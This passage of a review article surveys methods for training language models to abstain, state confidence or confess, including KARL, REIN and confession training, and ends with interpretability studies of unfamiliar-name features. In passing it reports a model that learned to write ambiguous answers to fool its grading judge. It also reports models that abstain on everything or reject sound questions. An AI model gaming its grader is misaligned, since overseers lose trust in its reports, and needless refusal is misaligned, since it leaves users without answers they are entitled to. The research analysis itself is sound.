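Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then applied reinforcement learning using problems from Song and colleagues' hallucination-tax study, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scores 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a small verifier model judges that the explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1. Correct formatting adds another point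 on both kinds of question.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right if the question is sound. A bare "I don't know" then scores better on average than answering only if the model is at least 83% sure that the question is unanswerable. This threshold falls to 60% if the model can correctly identify what is missing. Like Song and colleagues' reward, this reward does not train a model to admit that it lacks a fact, because "I don't know" scores below a wrong answer on a sound question that is too hard for the model.

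| Version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Right, answerable questions | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Gap correctly named, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without the reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
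| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions was 8 points higher than the untrained model's, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on these questions. But the version trained without unanswerable questions scored ten points higher than Abstain-R1 and almost never wrongly said "I don't know", so learning to abstain evidently left the model substantially worse at answerable questions than it would otherwise have been.

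The reward for naming the gap helped by only about 5 points. The fine-tuning examples mattered much more. A version trained by reinforcement learning alone abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but correctly named the gap in only 8.5%. Putting five examples in the prompt also produced most of the improvement without any training. Still, Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (52%), although DeepSeek-R1 wrongly abstained on only 8.5% of answerable ones.

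### Stopping once the gap is clear

Tsvilodub and colleagues began with an experiment on people. The 83 participants whose results they analysed recognised unanswerable questions better than chance, and took about as long over them as over answerable ones. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their chain of thought to identify the missing information, but then kept going. The reward in this study therefore penalises whatever the model writes after that point:

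reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the chain of thought, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model first identifies missing information in sentence 10 and abstains correctly, the reward is 0.92 if the chain ends at sentence 12 and 0.625 if it ends at sentence 40. The model could also raise its reward by first mentioning the missing information later, but in practice the chains became shorter instead.

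Across four models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, correct abstention rose by 17.5 points on average (14.7% in the abstract), but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The average chain of thought on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591.

The controls show that better abstention did not require shorter reasoning. Rewarding only correct answers and correct abstentions also improved abstention in all four model families, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points and barely shortened the reasoning chains. Penalizing every token beyond a minimum cut the chains to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The new reward therefore helps models abstain well with fewer tokens, but the evidence that brevity itself makes a model more honest is weaker.

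In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce Judge-Then-Solve, a method in which the model checks the question and writes a verdict of answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If the verdict is unanswerable, the model must stop immediately. They fine-tuned two models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning to reward following the format, agreement between verdict and response, and correct behaviour, with a small adjustment for length. They deducted a point when the model abstained on an answerable question.

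They also measured how often each model detected missing information and how often it abstained, using the problems from Fan and colleagues and four parts of AbstentionBench.

| Noticed / abstained | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45% / 19% | 53% / 21% |
| Prompt to check the question first | 57% / 53% | 73% / 66% |
| Reinforcement learning without the verdict | 65% / 53% | 69% / 64% |
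| Judge-Then-Solve | 89% / 89% | 73% / 72% |

The two models improved for different reasons. Judge-Then-Solve made the DeepSeek model much better at detecting gaps. The Qwen model detected no more gaps than it did with a prompt, so its advantage over prompting came from abstaining more often when it detected one. The required format leaves a model little room to write "unanswerable" and then answer, which makes the near-perfect agreement between detecting and abstaining less impressive.

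### Checking the question before answering

Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, check the user's question against a source of facts without changing the model that answers it. GPT-4o-mini first turns the question into a logical form, so "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for Best Director?" becomes Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Best Director). A search program then looks for the closest match in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as pairs of things joined by a relation. If GPT-4o-mini finds a conflict between the question and the match, the system adds a note that the question contains a false premise and passes both to the model that will answer.

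On questions about the arts, GPT-4o-mini detected 44% of false premises when asked directly. With the best search program, it detected 89% using the original wording and 94% using the logical form, so most of the improvement came from having the facts. The logical form was more useful on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. It hardly changed detection (96% without it and 94% with it) but reduced false alarms from 39% to 16%.

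Better detection did not lead to much better answers. With no help, GPT-4o-mini answered 83.8% of the arts questions correctly. The full system raised this to 92.4%, but so did a general warning that the question might contain a false premise. Across the six models tested, the system beat the best simpler method by 0 to 2.8 points. All of these accuracies are multiples of 1/105, which suggests that the test had 105 questions and the largest gain was three more correct answers.

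The test is also easier than it sounds. The questions are yes-or-no questions, and a "false premise" means that the right answer is no, so a correct note reveals the answer. A question such as "Who first travelled to Mars?" would be harder, because a database with no record of a trip to Mars may not state that nobody has gone. This kind of check also cannot detect that a problem about James omits the length of his sprints. However, it can supply facts that the model never learned, which training a model to examine premises cannot do.

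### Examining premises or recognising trick questions

A model could do well on many of these tests without examining the premises. Deleting a number from a textbook problem may leave text that looks odd because it has too few numbers, and the model may have seen the original problem in pretraining. It could then learn to answer "insufficient information" to problems that look a certain way.

Qiu and colleagues provide the best evidence against this. They tested their models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems. After training, Qwen2.5-3B flagged 89% of the incomplete problems and fewer than 2% of the complete ones (calculated from its reported precision). GRIL also helped with gaps that don't come from deleting a sentence. Detection rose from 49% to 89% on Fan and colleagues' mismatched word problems and from 30% to 99% on their formulas with undefined variables. Detection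 also improved on commonsense questions and questions that combine several facts, but the researchers had made those gaps by the same deletion procedure.

Abstain-R1 transferred less well. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 59 points on its main test, which draws on the same collections as its fine-tuning examples. On Abstain-QA, which it had not seen in training, abstention rose from 30% to 40%, while wrong abstentions rose from 15% to 17%. Much of what it learned seems specific to the kinds of question it was trained on.

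Prompts can also make transfer look better than it is. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained and tested their models with a prompt that warned of missing information. In Li and colleagues' test, an instruction to check raised o4-mini's rate from 4% to 74%, so a model that does well with a warning may do badly without one. A more demanding test would be to train a model on questions with missing numbers, then give it contradictions like the one about the German books, with no warning and with sound versions of the questions mixed in.

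Including sound versions of the questions matters because every method here can lead a model to reject a good question. The figures below come from different test sets, so comparing them doesn't show which method works best.

| After training | Rejected, incomplete or unanswerable questions | Rejected, sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL, Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 2% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 89% | 8% |
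| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 72% | 5% |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | 68% | 20% |

Before training, the two models that Gu and colleagues used answered every sound question. Gu and colleagues argue that occasional needless abstention is acceptable in fields like medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm. How often a model abstains needlessly depends on how many of the questions people ask are flawed. In the training data for these methods, typically between 30% and 60% were. If only 5% of 1,000 real questions were flawed, the trained DeepSeek model would correctly reject about 44 of the 50 flawed questions and wrongly reject about 72 of the 950 sound ones. These mistakes do less harm if the model asks a clarifying question, which the user can resolve with one more message, than if it says "I don't know" and leaves a solvable problem unsolved.

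## Training models to admit what they do not know

A model that has learned to spot missing premises may still invent a date when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, because the question has no missing premise and the model simply doesn't know the answer. Abstain-R1's reward did not cover gaps in the model's knowledge. Other researchers train models to decline ordinary questions that the models would probably get wrong.

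The first methods used supervised fine-tuning. For *R-Tuning* (2024), Zhang, Diao and colleagues sorted training questions by whether the model could already answer them, and fine-tuned it to express uncertainty about those it could not. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues used a similar method with sampled answers, and in one version they also trained the model to state its confidence. These methods need new labels for each model, and the labels go out of date as training changes what the model can answer. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it scores the model's current answers.

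### How a reward treats an abstention

Suppose a model answers the same question eight times during training. It is right twice and wrong four times, and says "I don't know" twice. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, favours the responses that score above the group's average.

| Reward | Group average | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 0.25 | 0.75 above | 0.25 below | 0.25 below |
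| +1 right, 0 abstention, −1 wrong | −0.25 | 1.25 above | 0.75 below | 0.25 above |

Under the first reward, training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. Under the ternary reward, it encourages abstentions, though less than right answers. If the model had been right four times and wrong twice, the average ternary reward would have been +0.25, and training would have discouraged the abstentions because they scored below that average. The ternary reward therefore encourages abstaining only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% confidence threshold for a 1-point penalty.

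*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this ternary reward to train two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions with retrieved documents provided.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
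| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The ternary model gave more right answers than the untrained one, but rewarding correctness alone would have raised accuracy further, as the fourth row shows. Compared with that row, treating abstentions as neutral lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20 points. Without the documents, the models had less room to improve in accuracy. Across four sets of questions, Llama's right answers fell from 32% to 31% on average, and its wrong answers from 53% to 21%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's right answers fell from 23% to 19%, and its wrong answers from 61% to 13%.

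Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions half a point or taking half a point away. The bonus lowered wrong answers to 15.8% but also lowered right answers to about 50%, and the deduction raised wrong answers to 26.9%. They conclude that a neutral reward is best. That conclusion depends partly on their main measure, a "truthfulness score" of right answers minus wrong ones, which is the average ternary reward. Someone who gives wrong answers more weight would prefer the model trained with the bonus.

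### Choosing the cost of a wrong answer

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) make the penalty for wrong answers adjustable. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and −λ for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

The researchers first tested whether stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt was enough to make models abstain when unsure. Eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong, and raising the penalty barely changed either figure. At a penalty of 100 points, a model with that error rate would have scored far better by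 never answering.

Training had much more effect. The first experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Trained with λ = 0, the model solved 84% of the puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about a fifth of the puzzles and was right on 95% of those it answered. With λ = 10, it was right on more than 99% of those it answered. About 80 steps into training, the λ = 10 model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it had returned to answering about 90% of them. With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

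A second experiment, with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, shows the tradeoff more clearly. With λ = 0, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. Setting λ to 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered right answers by only about one point. Setting λ to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Compared with λ = 1, the λ = 10 model gave up about 25 points of right answers to avoid 3.5 points of wrong ones. This is close to what the reward favors, because about 88% of the answers it gave up would have been right, just below the 91% threshold for answering.

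Errors matter more to some users than to others, so one model that adapts to a stated penalty would be more useful than several models each trained for a single penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying the penalty, λ, and including its value in the prompt. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. They suspect that the training treats the changing penalty partly as noise.

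The specialists can also work in sequence. The most cautious model tries first, and whenever a model abstains, a less cautious one tries. This sequence got 90% of the mathematics problems right, close to the 91% from a majority vote over sixteen answers, and used only 1.6 model calls on average. But wrong answers rose to almost 10%, which undid most of the reduction in errors. Leaving out the final model (λ = 0) kept wrong answers to 6.9%, with 88.5% right.

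### When training collapses into silence

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the ternary reward can make a model stop answering altogether. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a batch size of 64 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions from real web searches, the abstention rate quickly rose to 100%. The model then stopped learning, because when all eight responses to a question are abstentions, each earns the group's average reward and GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages any of them.

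Gao and colleagues trace this to questions that the model never gets right early in training. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example, each abstention is 0.3 standard deviations above the average, but it would be 1.7 above if the two right answers were wrong. At first, the most common kind of group that affects abstention contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so training pushes the model strongly towards "I don't know" before it has learned which questions it can answer. Lowering the reward for abstaining would not help, because even if an abstention earned −0.99 and a wrong answer −1, dividing by the standard deviation would still put the abstention 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

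The KARL method changes the reward depending on whether any of the eight answers in a group is right. If at least one is right, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, which favors neither answering nor abstaining when no response is right. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward.

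| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's reward, one stage only | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL's reward on its own did about as well as the fixed ternary reward, so the full method's advantage comes mainly from the first stage. The model must still abstain sometimes by the end of that stage. When every first-stage question used the plain reward, the model stopped saying "I don't know" and did not start again in the second stage, because it produced no abstentions to reward.

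Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL raised accuracy by 4 points over the untrained model. Compared with the plain reward, it gave nearly 14 points fewer right answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones, so it avoided about two wrong answers for each right answer it lost. How good that trade is depends on the stakes, as does the comparison with the ternary reward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions, KARL got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong, while the ternary reward got 11.9% right and 5.1% wrong. KARL does much better on the paper's reliability score, 51 to 26, but the ternary reward does better on right answers minus wrong ones, 7 to 2.

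These models answered the factual questions in at most 64 tokens and with no chain of thought, so the large fall in wrong answers did not require written reasoning. The grading had to be done carefully, because when a language model judged whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention, the trained model learned to write ambiguous responses that could pass as either right or uncertain. The researchers switched to searching for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and sent only the remaining responses to the judge.

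### Rewarding stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can give an answer and say how likely it is to be right, leaving the user to decide whether 60% is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with the reward:

reward = *a* − (*c* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer earns 0.91 and a wrong one loses 0.49.

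If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *c* equals *q*, where it is *q*². A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it claims certainty. Under Zou and colleagues' confidence reward, claiming certainty would score higher than stating 0.7. Because *q*² increases with *q*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

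Some other calibration scores would undermine this second incentive. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and reported 50% confidence would get an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions. For their method, they also prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. They then tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

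| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, prompted to analyse uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, no analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

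The comparison separates the effect of reasoning about uncertainty from the effect of rewarding honesty about it. The reasoning alone reduced calibration error on HotpotQA by only 0.03, while the reward alone reduced it by 0.28. Combining the two worked best, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the trained model stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer, its calibration error would be close to zero. A better measure of this ability is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, which would be 50% for a model that couldn't tell them apart. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 69%, while the probability that the correctness-only model gave to the words of its own answer scored 72%. On the other sets, the trained model scored higher, at 68%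 to 60%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar questions is often still high, and that the model sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers.

When the penalty for wrong answers is fixed and known in advance, training a model directly on that penalty may work better than training it to state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in a similar way and let it answer only when that confidence was above the appropriate threshold. On their mathematics problems, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than this model whenever wrong answers carried a penalty.

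*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends confidence rewards to parts of an answer, so that a model can flag individual claims as uncertain instead of withholding the whole response. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics. On SimpleQA, which was not used in training, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. The researchers interpret calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects and doesn't depend on knowledge. That may be right, but a model that gets nearly everything wrong can also reach a low calibration error by stating low confidence every time.

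### Reflection and abstention in one model

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the reasoning claim and the honesty claim together. It trains a model to write a chain of thought that reaches a draft answer, then a reflection that judges the draft, then a final answer, which may be "I don't know". The reflection is meant to catch reasoning errors, and the option to answer "I don't know" is meant to prevent knowledge errors.

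In one of their examples, a shop with 120 apples sells a third in the morning and a quarter of the remainder in the afternoon. The model's draft takes a quarter of the original 120 and ends with 50 apples. In the reflection, the model identifies the mistake and recalculates, and the final answer should be 60.

Two parts of the reward correspond to the two claims. The reflection reward is +1 if the model judges its draft accurately in the reflection and −1 otherwise. The abstention reward depends on sixteen sampled responses. If none is right, "I don't know" gets +1. If at least one is right, "I don't know" gets −1 and a right answer gets +1. Other terms reward correct final answers and proper formatting. All the reinforcement learning used grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

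The main result is that what Huang and colleagues call a hallucination proxy fell by 58–72%, while the models still answered 86–91% of questions on average. The proxy is the share of wrong drafts that the reflection endorses as correct, so it measures false confidence rather than false answers. The following figures for Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the paper's results, show what happened to the final answers. They are averages over GSM8K, harder mathematics, science questions and yes-or-no common-sense questions.

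| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Prompt permitting "I don't know" | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Self-checking reward (S²R), no abstention | 74% | 26% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 67% | 23% | 9% |
| REIN | 72% | 19% | 10% |

Wrong answers fell by nearly half from the base model, a smaller drop than the proxy's 72%. A prompt that let the model abstain achieved most of this reduction without training, but it also lost many more right answers. S²R, which trains a model to check and correct itself, gave the most right answers, and REIN gave the fewest wrong ones.

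An ablation on GSM8K compared four versions of the model to separate the effects of reflection and abstention. All four had the same initial fine-tuning and the same rewards for correctness and format.

| Rewards added | Right | Wrong | Wrong drafts endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.6% | 15.2% | 28% |
| Reflection | 85.2% | 14.8% | 19% |
| Abstention | 84.3% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Both | 85.0% | 8.8% | 11% |

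Rewarding accurate reflection lowered the rate of wrong answers by 0.4 percentage points, about five problems out of 1,319, while rewarding abstention lowered it by 6 points. Reflection made the model's verdicts on its drafts more accurate, but the rate of wrong answers fell mainly because the model declined to answer some problems. Training with two or three rounds of reflection reduced false endorsements further, to 8% and 6%, but right answers fell to 80% and 78%.

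Huang and colleagues also compared each draft with the model's final answer on all four tests. Of 747 wrong drafts, the model corrected 82, replaced 210 with "I don't know" and still gave a wrong answer for 455. Abstention therefore prevented more than twice as many wrong answers as correction did. The model also changed 22 of the 2,454 correct drafts to wrong answers and replaced 33 with "I don't know".

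The 455 remaining errors show the limits of the method. The reflections endorsed at most about 15% of wrong drafts on any of the tests, so in most of these cases the reflection must have questioned the draft, yet the final answer was still wrong. In one example, the model solves *x*² − 4 = 0 and records only 2 as its answer. Its reflection correctly notes that there are two roots, but the final answer is still 2. Huang and colleagues argue that REIN admits its errors, but a user who sees only the final answer would not see the admission.

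The test also covers gaps in skill better than gaps in knowledge. A GSM8K problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, so a model that fails sixteen times usually lacks skill rather than knowledge. The science and common-sense questions need some outside facts, but the only trivia comparison is small and covers three other methods. These results don't show how often the model would invent a fact such as a person's birthday.

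The abstention reward also uses a loose test of what a model knows, since one right answer in a group of sixteen is enough to pass. A model that is right only 10% of the time will pass in 81% of groups. In those groups, the abstention term penalises "I don't know" but not a wrong answer, so it favours a guess that will probably be wrong. KARL's reward has a milder version of this problem, since it penalises abstentions and wrong answers equally and samples only eight answers.

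Huang and colleagues report gains for two other models. One is an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, whose results before training are identical to the Llama results. This looks like a copying error, so that model's gains are best ignored.

### Confessing after the answer

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI also trains a model to judge its own output, but only after it has answered. The model responds as usual and is then asked for a confession, an account of how well the response complied with its instructions and policies. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can admit that it guessed without losing reward.

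OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking this way and tested it on hallucination, following instructions, deceptive scheming and exploiting flaws in a reward. When its answer was at fault, it often confessed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. OpenAI found some support for this assumption, especially for serious misconduct.

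Training a model to confess that it invented a birthday doesn't train it to stop inventing birthdays, because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. This separation is deliberate, since taking away reward when the model confesses would encourage it to hide its faults. Confessions are useful if something acts on them, such as a program that withholds the answer or warns the user. They can't reveal errors that the model doesn't recognise, such as a popular misconception it has learned as fact.

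### Self-knowledge or a learned cue

A model could learn to say "I don't know" by checking its own knowledge, or by recognising the kinds of question for which it was rewarded for abstaining. Both would look the same on questions like those in training, so tests on new kinds of question are better for telling them apart.

Supervised fine-tuning did badly when Wei and colleagues tested it on a different kind of problem from those used in training. They trained a Llama model with R-Tuning on factual questions, then gave it GSM8K math problems. It abstained on 91% of them, although it could solve 83% before the training. It had evidently learned to abstain in a way that had little connection to what it could solve. Their ternary model abstained on fewer than 3% of the same problems and solved 85%.

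Reinforcement learning often transferred well in other tests too. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama on general questions with KARL, its wrong answers on a biomedical set fell from 44% to 10%, while right answers rose slightly. But the fixed ternary reward lowered its share of right answers by 17 points on that set and by 11 on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The choice of training questions also matters. When Gao and colleagues trained the model only on easy questions, about 90% of which it already got right, it abstained on just 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

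Several of the studies also report that models abstain more on harder questions. REIN's abstention rate rose from 2% on two-step GSM8K problems to 15% on those with five or more steps. Reinforced Hesitation's λ = 1 model abstained on about 10% of easy logic puzzles and 60% of hard ones. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because difficulty is often visible in the question. A model could learn to decline long puzzles without knowing its own abilities.

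REIN's abstentions were more precise than that rule would probably allow. On GSM8K, 83% of its abstentions were on problems that the model failed to solve in 64 further attempts. I calculate from the reported rates that these problems made up about 7% of the test, so random abstention would have been right about that often.

An abstention may reflect one failed attempt more than the limits of the model. When Mohamadi and colleagues had the λ = 1 model retry each logic puzzle on which it abstained, up to 64 times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Roughly four in five of the extra answers were right. The model had been declining many puzzles it could solve, apparently because a particular chain of thought had gone badly. Abstaining gives useful information about that chain of thought, but "I don't know" overstates the model's ignorance. Repeated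 attempts would be less likely to help with a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

A stricter test would use two models that know different facts. Researchers could train both with the same reward and then ask them questions of the same length, subject and style. Half would be questions that only the first model could answer before training, and half would be questions that only the second could. If abstention reflects self-knowledge, each model should decline mainly the questions that the other can answer. If both decline the same questions, they have learned to respond to a cue in the questions rather than to what they know.

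## What the inside of the model shows about the causes

Researchers can also test whether a model's activations already differ between facts it can recall and facts it can't. If they do, honesty training only has to make the answer depend on that difference. Otherwise, a reward for abstaining can only teach the model to respond to surface features of the question.

### Reading and altering activations

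As a model processes a token, each layer adds to the values in a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A probe may predict from these numbers that the model will get a basketball player's birthday wrong, but it may have detected only something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as an unusual spelling.

Altering the activations is a stronger test. If the model declines questions about famous players when researchers strengthen a signal of unfamiliarity, but still answers them when researchers add random signals of the same size instead, the unfamiliarity signal influences the decision.

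A common tool for finding such signals is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the residual stream *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given token, and the directions with nonzero strengths often match something a person can name. Researchers call these directions features. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to *x*, giving *x* + α*d*.

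Steering with a large α can push the activations outside the range the model produces on its own. The result then shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

### Familiar names and the decision to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They describe a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features for familiar names suppress this circuit, so the model answers. This can also happen when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact, and the model then makes up an answer.

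Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and tested them by steering. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that applied across all four subjects, they ranked each feature by its lowest score on any subject and chose the highest-ranked ones.

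The best features were in the middle layers. One, for known names, was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another, for unknown names, was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, the unknown-name feature was active more often, and the known-name feature less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

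Consider what happens when someone asks the 2-billion-parameter chat model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist:

1. By the last token of the name, the early layers have combined its parts, and the unknown-name feature is active.
2. This feature weakens the attention that later parts of the network pay to the name. For a known player, those parts would copy facts such as his birthplace from the name to the end of the question.
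3. The model declines to answer.
4. If the researchers add the known-name direction instead, the model invents an answer about Wilson Brown.

When Ferrando and colleagues instead added the unknown-name direction to a question about a famous player, the model declined to answer. In a test on 100 questions about unknown names, adding this direction raised the rate of declining to almost 100% for all four subjects. Altering the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction sharply reduced that rate. For comparison, they also steered the model with ten random features.

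The misfire could explain why DeepSeek-V3 produced a plausible date for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. His name appears on many research papers, so a model may treat it as familiar even if it has never seen his birthday. The familiar name would then suppress the model's tendency to decline, and it would answer instead. This is only an illustration, since neither study examined DeepSeek-V3.

The two studies describe slightly different circuits. In one, the model declines by default and a familiar name switches this off, whereas Gemma seems to decline mainly because it detects an unfamiliar name. Removing the unknown-name direction had a large effect on Gemma, but adding the known-name direction made it decline only slightly less, when it should have declined much less if declining were its default. If its detection of familiar names failed, a model that declines by default would still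 decline, while a model like Gemma would answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also didn't test the misfire directly. They classified names rather than facts, so a player can count as known even if the model lacks his date of birth. They steered with about twice the normal size of the residual stream, a very strong intervention. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. They found other features that seem to represent uncertainty and predict wrong answers, which may be closer to what an honest model would need.

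Their most useful result for honesty training is that features the autoencoders learned from the base model, before any chat training, also control when the chat model declines to answer. To reduce hallucination, Google had included examples of declining in its fine-tuning data. This fine-tuning appears to have connected an existing signal of unfamiliarity to a new behaviour, which is easier than teaching a model to recognise what it doesn't know.

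### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons, the basic units of the network, that are associated with hallucination. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not obscure the signal.

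Researchers measured each neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its layer. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, with a penalty that forced most weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight are called H-Neurons. Across the six models, the classifiers used between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons.

The table shows how accurately classifiers recognised false answers, first using randomly chosen neurons and then using the H-Neurons. Both sets contained the same number of neurons. Half of the answers were false, so guessing would score 50%.

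| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62% → 78% | 59% → 76% | 81% → 91% |
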